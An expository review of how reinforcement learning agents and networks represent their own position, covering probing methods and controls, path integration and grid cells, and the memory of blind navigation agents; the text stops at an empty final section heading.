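# Self-location and body self-models in reinforcement learning agents and robots

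## What it means for an agent to represent itself, and how this is tested

An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions. A learned agent represents itself when it encodes facts about itself: where it is, what body it has, which parts of the world respond to its actions, and how much time has passed. Some agents are neural networks that learn to play a game or cross a simulated building by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network so that its actions earn more of a numerical reward. Others are robots that learn from recordings of their own movements. Engineers sometimes design a self-representation into an agent. In other agents, researchers have to find out by experiment whether one exists and whether it affects behaviour.

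### The agent and its environment

At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t and the agent receives an observation o_t. The agent then chooses an action a_t using its policy, a function that maps what it has observed to an action. The environment moves to a new state, the agent receives a reward (often zero), and the next step begins. An episode is one run from start to reset.

Most tasks of interest are partially observable, meaning that the observation reveals only part of the state. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in ForageWorld, a survival game where the agent sees a 9-by-11-cell window of a 96-by-96-cell arena, or about 1% of it. Two places can look identical, and a policy that reacts only to the current observation cannot tell them apart. For this reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) holds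 that competent behaviour requires an internal belief about the hidden state and a way to update it.

In this field, a belief is a probability for every possible state, given the whole history of observations and actions. After each action, the agent shifts these probabilities according to what that action usually does. It then raises the probability of states that would make the latest observation likely and lowers the rest. The agent can discard the history because the belief keeps everything from it that matters for acting well. Calculating the belief exactly requires the rules of the environment, which a learning agent generally lacks, and in large environments it takes too much computation even when the rules are known.

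Designers therefore often use a recurrent network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next:

h_t = f(h_(t-1), o_t, a_(t-1))

The vector h_t is the recurrent state, the agent's memory within an episode, and training determines the function f. Like the belief update, f combines the old summary, the new observation and the action just taken. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether the recurrent state also comes to resemble the belief. They trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions in tasks small enough for the true belief to be computed or approximated. Over training, the recurrent state came to share more information with the belief about variables relevant to the task, and less with the belief about irrelevant variables.

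In a navigation task, the state s_t includes the agent's own position, so we can expect a network that learns the task well to keep some record of it. But the formalism does not distinguish the agent's position from a door's position, since both are entries in s_t.

### Position, body, control and time

Position covers where the agent is and which way it faces. Body covers its shape and how it moves, including the lengths of its limbs, the angles of its joints, and which motor bends which joint. Control covers which changes in the world are caused by the agent's actions and which would have happened anyway. Time is the number of steps since the episode began, or the number that remain. An agent can have some of these without the others. For example, a chess program controls sixteen pieces but has no position on the board, and a robot arm bolted to a bench has a body to model even though it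 stays in one place.

Any statement about position needs a frame of reference. Allocentric coordinates are fixed to the environment ("column 3, row 2"), and egocentric coordinates are fixed to the agent's body ("two cells ahead and one to the left"). If the agent is at p with heading θ and an object is at g, the object's egocentric offset is R(−θ)(g − p), where R is a rotation. The conversion multiplies distances by the sine and cosine of the heading. A method that only adds up weighted activity cannot do this, which makes the two frames distinguishable in practice. Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained separate decoders for allocentric and egocentric coordinates to find out which frame is encoded more strongly in their agents' recurrent state.

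### Built-in and emergent representations

A representation is built-in when the designers train for it directly. In some of their experiments, Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave the network an extra output for the agent's coordinates and penalized the squared distance between predicted and true position in the training objective. Finding position in that network's recurrent state is mainly evidence that the penalty worked.

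An emergent representation is one that appears although training rewarded only the task. It is evidence that, for that kind of network with those observations, the task favours keeping track of the represented quantity. The distinction between emergent and directly trained representations is not always sharp. Designers who never train an agent to represent its position still choose its sensors, and a sensor for the agent's own coordinates supplies much of that information. Some networks also learn by predicting their next observation, an objective that is separate from the task's reward but does not directly train them to represent themselves.

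### Three grades of evidence

The claim that an agent "represents its position" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the last. The first is that the position is decodable, meaning an outsider can work it out from the network's internal activity. The second is that the agent uses the position, so changing the internal record changes what the agent does. The third is that the agent treats the position as its own, rather than as one more fact about the scene.

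In a working paper, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues describe a minimal notion of self as a representation of one's body at a place and time, together with a tag that marks it as the agent taking the actions. The published study, *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), keeps both parts. Suppose a screen shows four identical figures, only one of which responds to the controls. A network might encode all four positions and use them, for instance to avoid collisions. It treats one position as its own only if something in its activity tags that figure as the one its actions move, and if the tag passes to another figure when control does. When only one figure moves, experiments can hardly distinguish this from using the position without a tag, because the agent's position and the position of the only moving thing are the same. Whether such a tag would make the representation one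 of oneself in the philosopher's sense is a separate question.

### Probes

To find out whether a quantity is decodable, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts the quantity from the network's internal activity. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which research on language models did much to develop. To probe an agent for its position, researchers run it for many episodes with its weights frozen, record h_t and the true position at every step, fit the probe on some of the recordings and score it on the rest. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, W h_t + b. A non-linear probe adds one or more hidden layers.

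Success with a linear probe shows that the quantity is present in a simple form that later layers of the same network could easily read. A non-linear probe can do much of the computation itself, so its success is harder to interpret. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this risk using selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned labels that it can learn only by memorising. On a grammatical labelling task, linear probes were more selective than non-linear ones of similar accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a reassuring result for networks that track whether a count is odd or even, with accuracy of at least 99.97% on the real labels and an average within 0.2 points of the 50% baseline on shuffled ones.

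Researchers disagree about which probe to prefer. Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument Belinkov recounts, favour the most complex probe because it gives the best estimate of how much information the network holds. They are right if the goal is to measure that amount. For self-representation, ease of access usually matters more, because the agent can use information about its position only through its remaining layers. In either case, a low score is weak evidence that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple or the researcher may have chosen the wrong coordinates. Probes can detect only what researchers choose to test for, a limit that *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also stresses.

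A high probe score should also be compared with the score from an untrained network, because random weights still preserve some information about the input. A recurrent network that has never been trained mixes each observation into its state, and traces of recent observations can remain for a while. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a significant amount from random features. In the untrained-network control, the researcher takes the same architecture with random weights, feeds it the same observations and actions, and fits a new probe of the same kind. The difference between the two scores is what training added. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this control with networks that keep one property of the trained weights and are otherwise random, which helps to identify what in the weights is responsible.

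### When the quantity is already in the input

Neuroscientists use the phrase "decoding from the retina" for a common mistake. A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from retinal activity, but this would not mean that the retina recognises objects. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) applies this warning to machine learning and connects it to the data processing inequality from information theory. In a chain of processing stages, no stage can contain more information about the source than the stage before it, so anything that can be decoded from a late stage could also be decoded from an earlier one by some decoder.

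This problem especially affects tests of self-location. For example, the "blind" navigation agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) receive their coordinates and heading at every step, so a probe that recovers their current position from memory would show little more than that the memory had kept it. Recovering an agent's position from fifty steps ago would show more, because that position is no longer in the current input and the network must have retained it. An agent that senses only its latest movement must add up its movements to work out its position.

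The inequality still applies to the history as a whole, because h_t cannot contain more information about position than the observations and actions up to step t. A network can, however, retain the relevant part of that history and put it in a usable form. A probe on the current observation alone is therefore a sensible extra baseline. If it scores as well as the probe on h_t, the experiment provides no evidence of memory.

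### Interventions

Networks can carry information they never use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, mentions leftovers from earlier processing as one source of such information. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property that did not help with the task the network had learned. To test whether a network uses information, researchers change its internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

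One kind of intervention removes information. If a probe reads the quantity along a direction w, the researcher replaces h with

h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which sets the activity along w to zero and leaves the rest alone. Position rarely lies along one direction, so a common procedure fits a new probe after each removal and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* makes the point bluntly: ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. The results of removal need care in both directions. A drop in performance may come from damage to neighbouring information, and an unchanged performance may mean that the network holds a second copy elsewhere. When Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from a language model, in work that Belinkov summarises, properties that were easy to decode did not always turn out to matter much to the model's predictions.

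The other kind of intervention replaces one value with another, which allows a sharper prediction. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) applies it to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The experimenters alter the network's activity until the probe's output is a board that differs in a single tile. The altered board permits different moves, so if the network's predictions now fit that board and not the real one, the representation had a causal effect. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same logic to a reinforcement learning agent. The experimenters add directions found by probes to the agent's recurrent state to steer it toward a worse plan than it would otherwise have followed.

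Recurrent networks need an even stricter test, because an edit at one step affects all later steps. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires that the edit produce the whole intended trajectory, and that its effect differ from the effects of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent looks for food on a 10-by-10 grid and sees only the cells next to it. A linear probe on its recurrent state predicts the agent's cell correctly at 60% of steps. The same kind of probe on an untrained network is correct at 45% of steps, and a uniform guess would be correct at 1%.

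The probe's accuracy of 60% is 59 percentage points above the 1% expected by chance, but 44 of those points, about three-quarters, come from the untrained network rather than from learning. The untrained network may do this well because 36 of the 100 cells touch a wall that the agent can see and, if every episode starts in the same cell, the last few actions narrow down the rest. Training added 15 points, cutting the probe's error rate from 55% to 40%.

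Even the 15-point gap between the trained and untrained networks needs checking. Both networks must receive the same trajectories, or the comparison will confuse differences in what they encode with differences in where they went. Chance is 1% only if the agent visits all cells equally often. If it spends a fifth of its time in one corner, a probe that always predicts that corner scores 20%. The gap should hold up across several trained and several untrained networks. A non-linear probe is also worth running on both. If it closes the gap, training mainly made the position easier for a linear probe to read.

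If the gap remains, the position is decodable and training made it more so, but this doesn't show that the agent uses it. Suppose the agent has earlier passed food in column 5 and is now in column 3 of the same row, heading right. The researcher edits the recurrent state so that the probe decodes the agent's position as column 7. If the agent uses this record to find the food, it should turn left, and a random edit of the same size should not have that effect. If the agent continues right, the result is ambiguous, because the probe may have found a by-product that the agent doesn't use, or a second record of position may have outweighed the edited one.

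A turn to the left would show that the agent uses the position, but not that it treats the position as its own. To show that, the researcher would have to add a second, identical figure to the grid, switch without warning which one the agent's actions control, and see whether the network starts steering by the position of the figure it now controls.

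## Keeping track of position from self-motion

An agent that senses its own movements but not its position can work out where it is by adding up those movements. This is called path integration, or dead reckoning among sailors. In 2018, two research groups trained neural networks to do it and found units that resembled the grid cells of the mammalian brain. Researchers have since argued about whether those units came from the task or from how the experimenters set up the training.

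### How path integration works

At each step the agent senses its velocity v_t, measured relative to its own body, and its turning speed ω_t. It first adds the latest turn to its heading θ, with Δt as the length of a step:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + ω_t Δt

It then rotates its displacement into the environment's frame and adds the result to its position p:

p_(t+1) = p_t + R(θ_(t+1)) v_t Δt

Here R is a rotation by the heading θ. If the agent only moves straight ahead at speed s, it adds s Δt cos θ to its x-coordinate and s Δt sin θ to its y-coordinate. Suppose it starts at the origin facing east, walks 3 metres, turns left by 90 degrees and walks another 4 metres. Its position estimate is now (3, 4), which is 5 metres from the origin. The agent can turn left about 143 degrees and walk straight back, along a line it has never walked.

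The equations give only the change since the start, so the starting position and heading have to come from somewhere else. They also carry every error forward. If the agent's heading estimate is one degree off throughout a straight walk of 100 metres, its position estimate ends up about 1.7 metres off (100 × sin 1°). A constant heading error rotates the whole estimated path about its starting point, so the position error disappears when the agent returns to its start. A biased turning sensor causes a larger error because the heading error keeps growing. If it grows by one degree every 10 metres, the position estimate is about 8.7 metres off after 100 metres.

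Random errors build up too, so *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* describes path integration without landmarks as better suited to short journeys. Over longer distances, an animal or robot needs an outside cue to correct its estimate.

### Grid cells and place cells

A place cell, in the hippocampus, fires when the animal is in one or a few particular spots. A grid cell, in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, fires at many spots, which form a lattice of equilateral triangles across the floor. Researchers often call the pattern hexagonal because each spot has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells form groups called modules. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and lattice spacing differs between modules.

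*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why grid cell modules suit path integration. With place cells, the active cell and the latest movement determine which cell should fire next, but every location needs its own cell. Modules keep this simple rule and need fewer cells. For example, three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions can cover a corridor of 60 positions with 12 cells, whereas a place code would need 60. This works because each position has a unique set of remainders when divided by 3, 4 and 5. Position 17 is (2, 1, 2), and a step to the right advances each module by one, to (0, 2, 3). The same rule works everywhere in the corridor.

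In *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells*, Burak and Fiete (2008) built a network by hand that works on this principle. Inputs carrying velocity and heading push a pattern of activity across the cells as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington also cite evidence from mice, in which removing a receptor from the region disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact.

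### Two networks trained to report position

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units. At each step the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction, and training penalized the squared distance between its two outputs and the animal's true x- and y-coordinates. The network did not have to work out direction by adding up turns, but it still had to convert speed and direction into displacements and add those up.

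After training, some units in Cueva and Wei's network were active on a regular lattice of locations. Others responded in parallel bands, along a wall, or in stable but irregular patches. The lattices followed the shape of the arena: they were rectangular in a square one and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones. To get these lattices, Cueva and Wei had to add noise to the units, penalize high activity, and set the speed input to zero much of the time, so that the network had to maintain its position estimate despite the noise. Without the penalty, no grid-like units formed.

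The same network also learned to correct errors in its position estimate. It received information about the walls only indirectly, because the simulated animal could not choose directions that led through them. Away from the walls, the squared error grew roughly in proportion to time, and contact with a wall reduced it. As a result, the error stayed stable over runs at least 10,000 times longer than the 500-step training runs.

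Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, gave their network speed and turning speed as inputs, so it had to keep track of heading as well as position. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, followed by a layer of 512 linear units. They trained it to predict the activities of simulated place cells and head-direction cells, computed from the animal's true position and heading. They also gave it the true starting point. After 15 seconds of movement in a 2.2-metre square, the network's position estimate was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm before training. The error before training is close to the 84 cm average error from always guessing the centre, if all positions were equally likely.

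Of the 512 linear units, 129 (25.2%) passed a test for hexagonal patterns, and the average over 100 retrainings was 23%. Their spacings fell into three clusters, with a ratio of about 1.5 between neighbouring ones. The result again depended on a constraint, here dropout, which silences a random half of the linear units at each training step. Without such regularization, no grid-like units appeared. Banino, Kumaran and colleagues (2018) point out in *Navigating with grid-like representations in artificial agents* that their patterns were hexagonal in both square and circular arenas, unlike those of Cueva and Wei.

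Both groups trained their networks to report position at every step, so self-location was built in and only the form of the position code emerged from training. Neither group's training objective explicitly rewarded lattices, though the later dispute is about whether such objectives favour them implicitly.

### What the code added to a navigation agent

Banino and colleagues then placed their network inside an agent that had to find a hidden goal in a simulated maze. Supervised learning continued to train the position network, while reinforcement learning trained a second LSTM, the policy, to choose actions. The position network now received noisy velocities and, about 5% of the time, a position estimate from the agent's camera. The policy received the linear layer's current activity and that layer's activity from the last time the agent reached the goal.

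In theory, an agent can compute a direct route from the two codes alone. In the 60-position corridor, an agent at 17 with a goal at 30 would compare (2, 1, 2) with (0, 2, 0), module by module. The only move that matches the differences, (1, 1, 3), and stays inside the corridor is 13 positions to the right.

Banino and colleagues compared this agent with one that received place-cell activity, with a standard reinforcement learning agent (A3C) that had no spatial code, and with a professional game player. Each arrival at the goal earned 10 points.

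| Average score per episode | Grid cell agent | Place cell agent | A3C | Professional player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-room maze | 346.5 | 258.8 | 137.0 | 261 |
| Maze with doors that open and close | 284.3 | 90.5 | 48.7 | 240.5 |
| Larger maze with doors, no retraining | 366.5 | 175.7 | 219.4 | not tested |
| Maze in which shortcuts open | 124.1 | 60.9 | 59.7 | not tested |

The human player had only ten practice episodes per maze, so the comparison is better evidence about the agents than about human ability. The place cell agent is the more informative control because it received place and head-direction activity computed from its true position and heading. A less accurate position signal therefore cannot explain its lower scores. The format of the code seems to have mattered, although the grid cell agent's linear layer also contained units that resembled border cells and head-direction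 cells.

The experimenters used two interventions to test how the policy used the stored goal code. When they replaced it with the code for a random location, the agent went directly to that location and circled it, which is good evidence that the policy uses the goal code. The agent also needs some record of its own position to take a direct route, but the experimenters did not edit that record.

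The other intervention silenced the most grid-like quarter of the goal code, which brought the average score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 when a random quarter was silenced. The grid-like units contributed more than the others, but the difference was small compared with the differences between agents. Banino and colleagues suggest that training with an incomplete code had made the networks partly robust to such damage.

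### Do the grids come from the task or from the training target?

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the optimizer and the way the targets encoded position. Most networks learned the task, with an error below 10 cm, but few developed even one grid-like unit.

Whether the networks formed grid cells depended on how the target position was encoded. Networks trained to output x- and y-coordinates, polar coordinates or simple bell-shaped place cells did not form them. Grid cells did form when each target cell had a peak of activity surrounded by a ring of suppression, but only for particular versions of that shape. Recorded place cells have no such ring, their firing fields vary in size, and many have several fields. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the target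 cells varied field sizes and multiple fields, the networks still tracked position accurately but no longer formed grid cells.

The theory of hand-built grid networks explains why the ring matters. Suppose the connection between two cells depends on the distance d between them, with strength

f(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²)

where the first term is excitation and the second is a broader inhibition. Up to a constant, the connections amplify a wave of spatial frequency k by

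α_E σ_E exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − α_I σ_I exp(−σ_I²k²/2)

Without the second term, this is largest at k = 0, which means uniform activity. Inhibition weakens the longest waves most. With suitable strengths and widths, the peak moves to some k* above zero, and patterns with a wavelength of 2π/k* grow. In a trained network, the correlations between target cells have the same effect as these connections, an equivalence that Schaeffer and colleagues take from earlier work by Sorscher and colleagues. A target with a suppressive ring therefore favours one spacing from the outset. In the experiments, the spacing followed the width of the target cells, and almost every network formed a single module, whereas an animal has several.

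These results weaken the claim that path integration by itself produces grid cells. They do not cast doubt on the networks' ability to track position, or show that the brain's grid cells have some other purpose. Sorscher and colleagues replied, and two further rebuttals followed. Dorrell and Whittington, reviewing the exchange, do not consider the need for finely tuned settings fatal to the theory, since the brain might use those settings. They consider the suppressive ring a more serious problem, because the theory depends on it and recordings do not support it.

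Later theory found a route to grids that does not need the ring. Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, start from a requirement on the code itself. If g(x) is the activity at position x, then each movement Δx must have one matrix W that updates the code correctly from every position:

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

The theory also requires that activity be limited and never negative, and that the code keep different positions distinguishable. The best code depends on how the theory scores distinguishability. If the score keeps rising as the codes for well-separated positions move further apart, a single grid module is best. If the score levels off, so that it mainly rewards separating positions that are still easy to confuse, the best code has several modules. Without the path-integration requirement, the optimum is place cells or cells with irregular multiple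 fields. When there are more cells than positions to distinguish, plain place cells are best in every case, so a large network may not need a grid code.

### Which units do the integrating?

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, trained Sorscher and colleagues' model, whose targets have the suppressive ring, in three environments with different target place cell locations. They then removed units to see which ones the network needed. Some of its 4,096 units were grid-like, and removing these hurt path integration about as much as removing the same number of units at random.

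A different group of 604 units was crucial for path integration. Most of them were active in parallel bands, and together their activity traced out a torus, the doughnut-shaped surface formed by combining two repeating coordinates. Removing 200 of these units broke the torus and left the network almost unable to path-integrate. Only 56 of the 604 were also among the 604 most grid-like units, fewer than the about 89 expected by chance.

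Dorrell and Whittington point to an explanation by Chu and colleagues, in which the network splits movement on a plane into two one-dimensional problems and tracks position along each direction with a set of band-like units. The network then builds grid-like units from the band-like ones because the training target favours grid-like units. This explanation is compatible with the silencing experiment by Banino and colleagues, because grid-like units can matter for planning a route without updating the position estimate. The experiment removed grid-like units from the stored goal code that the policy used, not from the network that integrated self-motion.

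In a fourth environment with new target locations, the network's error stayed near its untrained level. Networks trained on 10 or 50 environments learned more slowly and developed less distinct spatial patterns. A network trained on three environments one after another lost accuracy in the earlier ones. Schøyen and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned a general, reusable solution.

Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own competing theory, judge that the field has largely converged on the view that grid cells are an accurate code for position that satisfies biological constraints and is easy to update from movement. The mechanism remains unsettled. No trained model has reproduced all the main features of biological grid cells, and standard recurrent networks seem to integrate movement differently from the brain, where cells tuned to both a lattice of positions and a heading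 appear to update the code.

The presence or absence of grid-like units is a poor test of self-location in artificial agents. The model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates without grid-like units, while Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, report grid-like behaviour in networks trained on non-spatial tasks. Decoding an agent's position from its internal state and then editing it there is a more direct test, and it also works for agents rewarded in training only for reaching a goal.

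## Maps in the memory of agents that navigate blind

Wijmans and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train agents to navigate unfamiliar houses without vision. Training rewarded only progress towards a goal, and the network had no mapping component. The agents still stored a record of each house in their recurrent state, and a second agent could use that record to take shorter routes. The agents receive their own coordinates, so the result shows that they remember places and obstacles, not that they can work out their current position.

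### The task and the agent

The houses are 3D scans of real buildings, which the agent explores in a simulator called AI Habitat. The agent's body is an upright cylinder 20 cm wide and 1.5 metres tall. At each step it can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. The goal is a point at a given offset from the start, between 1.2 and 30 metres away in the tests. To succeed, the agent must choose to stop within 20 cm of that point in no more than 2,000 steps.

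The agent has no camera and no sense of touch. Its inputs are the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading relative to the start, its previous action, and a signal that changes when the goal is less than half a metre away. Wijmans and colleagues describe the agent as sensing only its own motion, but the simulator adds up the movements without error before the network receives them. The network therefore does not have to learn path integration, which Banino and colleagues' networks did have to learn.

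The agent's memory is an LSTM with three layers of 512 units. Each unit carries two numbers from step to step, which makes 3,072 in all, and they return to zero when a new episode begins. If d_t is the length of the shortest walkable route from the agent to the goal, each step earns

r_t = d_t − d_(t+1) − 0.001

and stopping at the goal earns 2.5. Because d_t follows the walkable route, a step that brings the agent closer to the goal in a straight line but deeper into a dead end earns a negative reward. The reward therefore carries information about the layout of the training houses. But the agent never receives the reward as an input, and the tests took place in 18 houses that were not among the 483 used for training. Anything in its memory about a test house must come from moving around in it.

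### Finding the way without sight

The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of the test episodes. To measure how direct its routes were, Wijmans and colleagues used a standard score called SPL (success weighted by path length), which is the average over all episodes of

S · d / max(d, l)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, d is the length of the shortest route and l is the length of the route taken. A successful trip of 16 metres where 10 would have been enough scores 0.625. On a scale of 0 to 100, the blind agent averaged 62.9. A sighted agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of houses, scored 83.0 with a similar success rate of 94.0%.

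The blind agent also had a higher SPL than the Bug algorithm, a classic wall-following method that heads straight for the goal and, on hitting a wall, follows it until it can get past. Wijmans and colleagues gave this algorithm an advantage by supplying the better direction to turn, left or right, at each wall. It always reached the goal, but its SPL was only 46.

This comparison suggests that the agent does more than react to walls, but it is not evidence of a map. The agent trained in hundreds of houses, so it could have learned habits that suit the usual layout of rooms and corridors. Those habits would shorten its routes even if it kept no record of the particular house it was in.

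Wijmans and colleagues also trained the same kind of network in a single house, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes. It learned near-perfect routes there, with an SPL of 99, but never succeeded in a new house. This agent stored the layout in its weights, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar house has to keep what it learns in its recurrent state. The agent in an unfamiliar house also spends most of each episode close to a wall, unlike the single-house agent. Wijmans and colleagues attribute this wall-following to the lack of sight, since the agent can locate obstacles only by bumping into them.

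### Units that register collisions

The agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision when it tries to move forward and its position changes less than usual. Wijmans and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the recurrent state to predict whether the latest action had led to a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time on new data. A probe that used only the ten most informative of the state's 3,072 numbers was right 96% of the time. A plot of those ten numbers showed four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward steps, and two for turns.

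This is strong evidence that collisions are decodable in a simple form, but weaker evidence about what training added. Wijmans and colleagues compare the probe with random guessing, at 50%, not with an untrained network. Two consecutive position readings are enough to identify a collision, so an untrained network might score well too. The 50% baseline is also too low if collisions are much rarer than other steps.

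The result also does not show that the agent uses those ten numbers. Showing this would require an intervention, such as setting the numbers to their usual collision values during an unobstructed step and checking whether the agent turns as if it had hit a wall.

### How far back the memory reaches

A record of the last collision needs only a short memory. Wijmans and colleagues tested whether older information also matters by rebuilding the recurrent state at every step, starting from zeros and using only the latest k observations. With k = 1, success fell to almost nothing, as expected, because an agent that has only its current position and its last action cannot tell a blocked step from a free one. Performance rose with k up to about 1,000 steps, in which the agent covers 89 metres on average.

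Unlike a probe, this test changes the memory and measures behaviour, so it gives evidence that the agent uses its memory. But the network had never acted with a shortened memory in training, so some of the loss in performance may come from the unfamiliar condition rather than the missing information. Wijmans and colleagues checked this by training new agents with fixed memory lengths. These agents did better than the original agent with its memory cut to the same length, which confirms that the first test overstates the need for a long memory. Even so, agents with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, did not match the agent with unrestricted memory. The agent does use old information, but the test does not show what that information is.

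### Transplanting the memory into a second agent

The most distinctive experiment tests whether the memory is useful for a new trip through the same house. A first agent travels from a start S to a goal T. The experimenters then copy its final recurrent state into a second agent, place that agent at S, and give it the same task. The second agent has the same sensors and architecture but its own weights, trained by reinforcement learning to navigate with a copied memory. This training doesn't affect the first agent, so the first agent is never rewarded for storing information for a successor. Neither agent encountered the test houses in training.

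The second agent scored an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. To measure how much of this gain came from the memory, the experimenters also tested the second agent with an empty memory and with the memory of an untrained network that they had moved along the first agent's path. The second agent scored about 13 points higher in SPL and 4 points higher in success rate with the first agent's memory than in either control. The untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one.

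Both controls must therefore have scored about 72, well above the first agent, so the memory adds closer to 13 points than 22. One reason for the controls' higher scores is that the second agent attempts only the trips that the first agent completed. Leaving out the first agent's failures would raise its score to about 66 (62.9 / 0.951). The second agent's score of 85.0 is about what the best sighted agents achieve, so Wijmans and colleagues also call the memory as valuable as vision. But the sighted agents are new to the house, while the second agent benefits from a complete earlier trip.

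The transplanted memory was equally useful for the return trip from T to S. This is evidence against the memory being only a list of actions to repeat, since such a list would lead the wrong way. But a list of places passed on the way would work in both directions, so the return trip alone does not show that the memory contains a map.

The routes provide more evidence. Wijmans and colleagues marked detours, stretches that roughly form a loop, by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. The average detour took 101 steps. They then computed the average distance from each point on the first agent's route to the nearest point on the second agent's route, and the same average in the other direction. If the first agent enters a side room and comes out again while the second walks past, the points in the side room are far from the second route, but every point on the second route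 is close to the first. The difference between the two averages indicates how much of the first agent's detours the second agent skipped. It was 0.52 with the trained memory, 0.23 with the untrained one and 0.21 with none.

The second agent also crossed ground that the first had not. On trips where the first agent's route was less efficient than average, the second agent was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of that route, and 0.55 metres on the return. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the memory includes inferences about unvisited space, such as the open middle of a room whose edges the agent has followed. These distances are only one or two forward steps, though, and the second agent has learned from its own training what houses are usually like, so it may need little more than a record of the path and some general knowledge of rooms to cut corners.

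In a harder version, the second agent received no position or heading readings. It had to work out its position from its own actions and allow for any collisions without sensing them. It still often completed trips of up to 5 metres, helped by an extra training reward for turning the right way. This is the only experiment here in which the input omits the agent's current position, and it suggests a limited ability to navigate by dead reckoning. Return trips were easier, partly because turning round and walking forward brings the agent closer to its destination.

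### What the transplant adds to a probe

A probe tests only for a quantity that the researcher chose in advance, whereas the transplant gives a second agent the whole memory and tests whether it navigates better. The transplant also shows that a network with the same architecture can act on the information, which an accurate probe does not show. The evidence is causal for the second agent, because changing its initial memory changed its routes.

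The evidence for the first agent is less direct. Training taught the second agent to read the memory, so in this respect it works like a very powerful non-linear probe. The first agent may store the same information without being able to use all of it. The shortened-memory test is evidence that the first agent uses its memory, but it cannot identify which information the agent uses. Together, the two experiments make it likely that the first agent navigates with a record of the house, but neither tests whether changing one remembered wall or doorway makes the agent take a different route.

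The transplant also provides more evidence about how the memory represents the house than about how it represents the agent. The copied memory comes from an agent standing at T, but the second agent starts at S, so any current position stored in the memory is wrong. The second agent still does as well going from S to T as it does on the return trip, where a stored position would be correct. Its sensors supply the right coordinates on both trips, and training could have taught it to ignore the old ones. The experiment doesn't require the memory to mark the path as the agent's own, and the second agent benefits from a path that another agent took.

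### Decoding a floor plan

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the first agent's final memory. This second network labels each cell of a 96-by-96 grid as free or blocked. They scored its maps only within 2.5 metres of places the agent had visited, using intersection over union, which is the area that the predicted and true maps share divided by the area that either one covers. The average was 32.5% for the trained agent's memory and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same paths.

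The gap shows that training made the layout easier to decode, but not how much of the map is in the memory, because the decoder has several non-linear layers and learns about houses from its own training data. For example, when an agent walks along one wall, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. The agent may have stored an expectation of that second wall, or the decoder may have added it. Training the same decoder on the agent's path and collisions, without the memory, would help separate these possibilities. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the decoder needs knowledge of typical houses as well as the agent's memory. Their attempt to decode maps from sighted agents gave mixed results.

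Overlap is also a poor measure of how useful a map is. One wrongly blocked doorway can ruin a route, while many wrong cells in the corner of a room may not matter. The 32.5% average is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone could navigate with the decoded map. In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024) used a version of the transplant as a training method. A blind helper navigates with a sighted agent's memory, and the helper's errors train that memory. They wanted a memory useful for making decisions, and did not train it to reconstruct the scene. Such a representation is closer to built-in than emergent, because its designers trained it to support navigation.

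An agent with a map in its memory does not necessarily plan. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the memory of a sighted agent that drove a real robot. They found evidence of somewhat precise plans over a limited horizon, and a link between long-term planning and the agent's learned estimate of future reward.

### Forgotten detours

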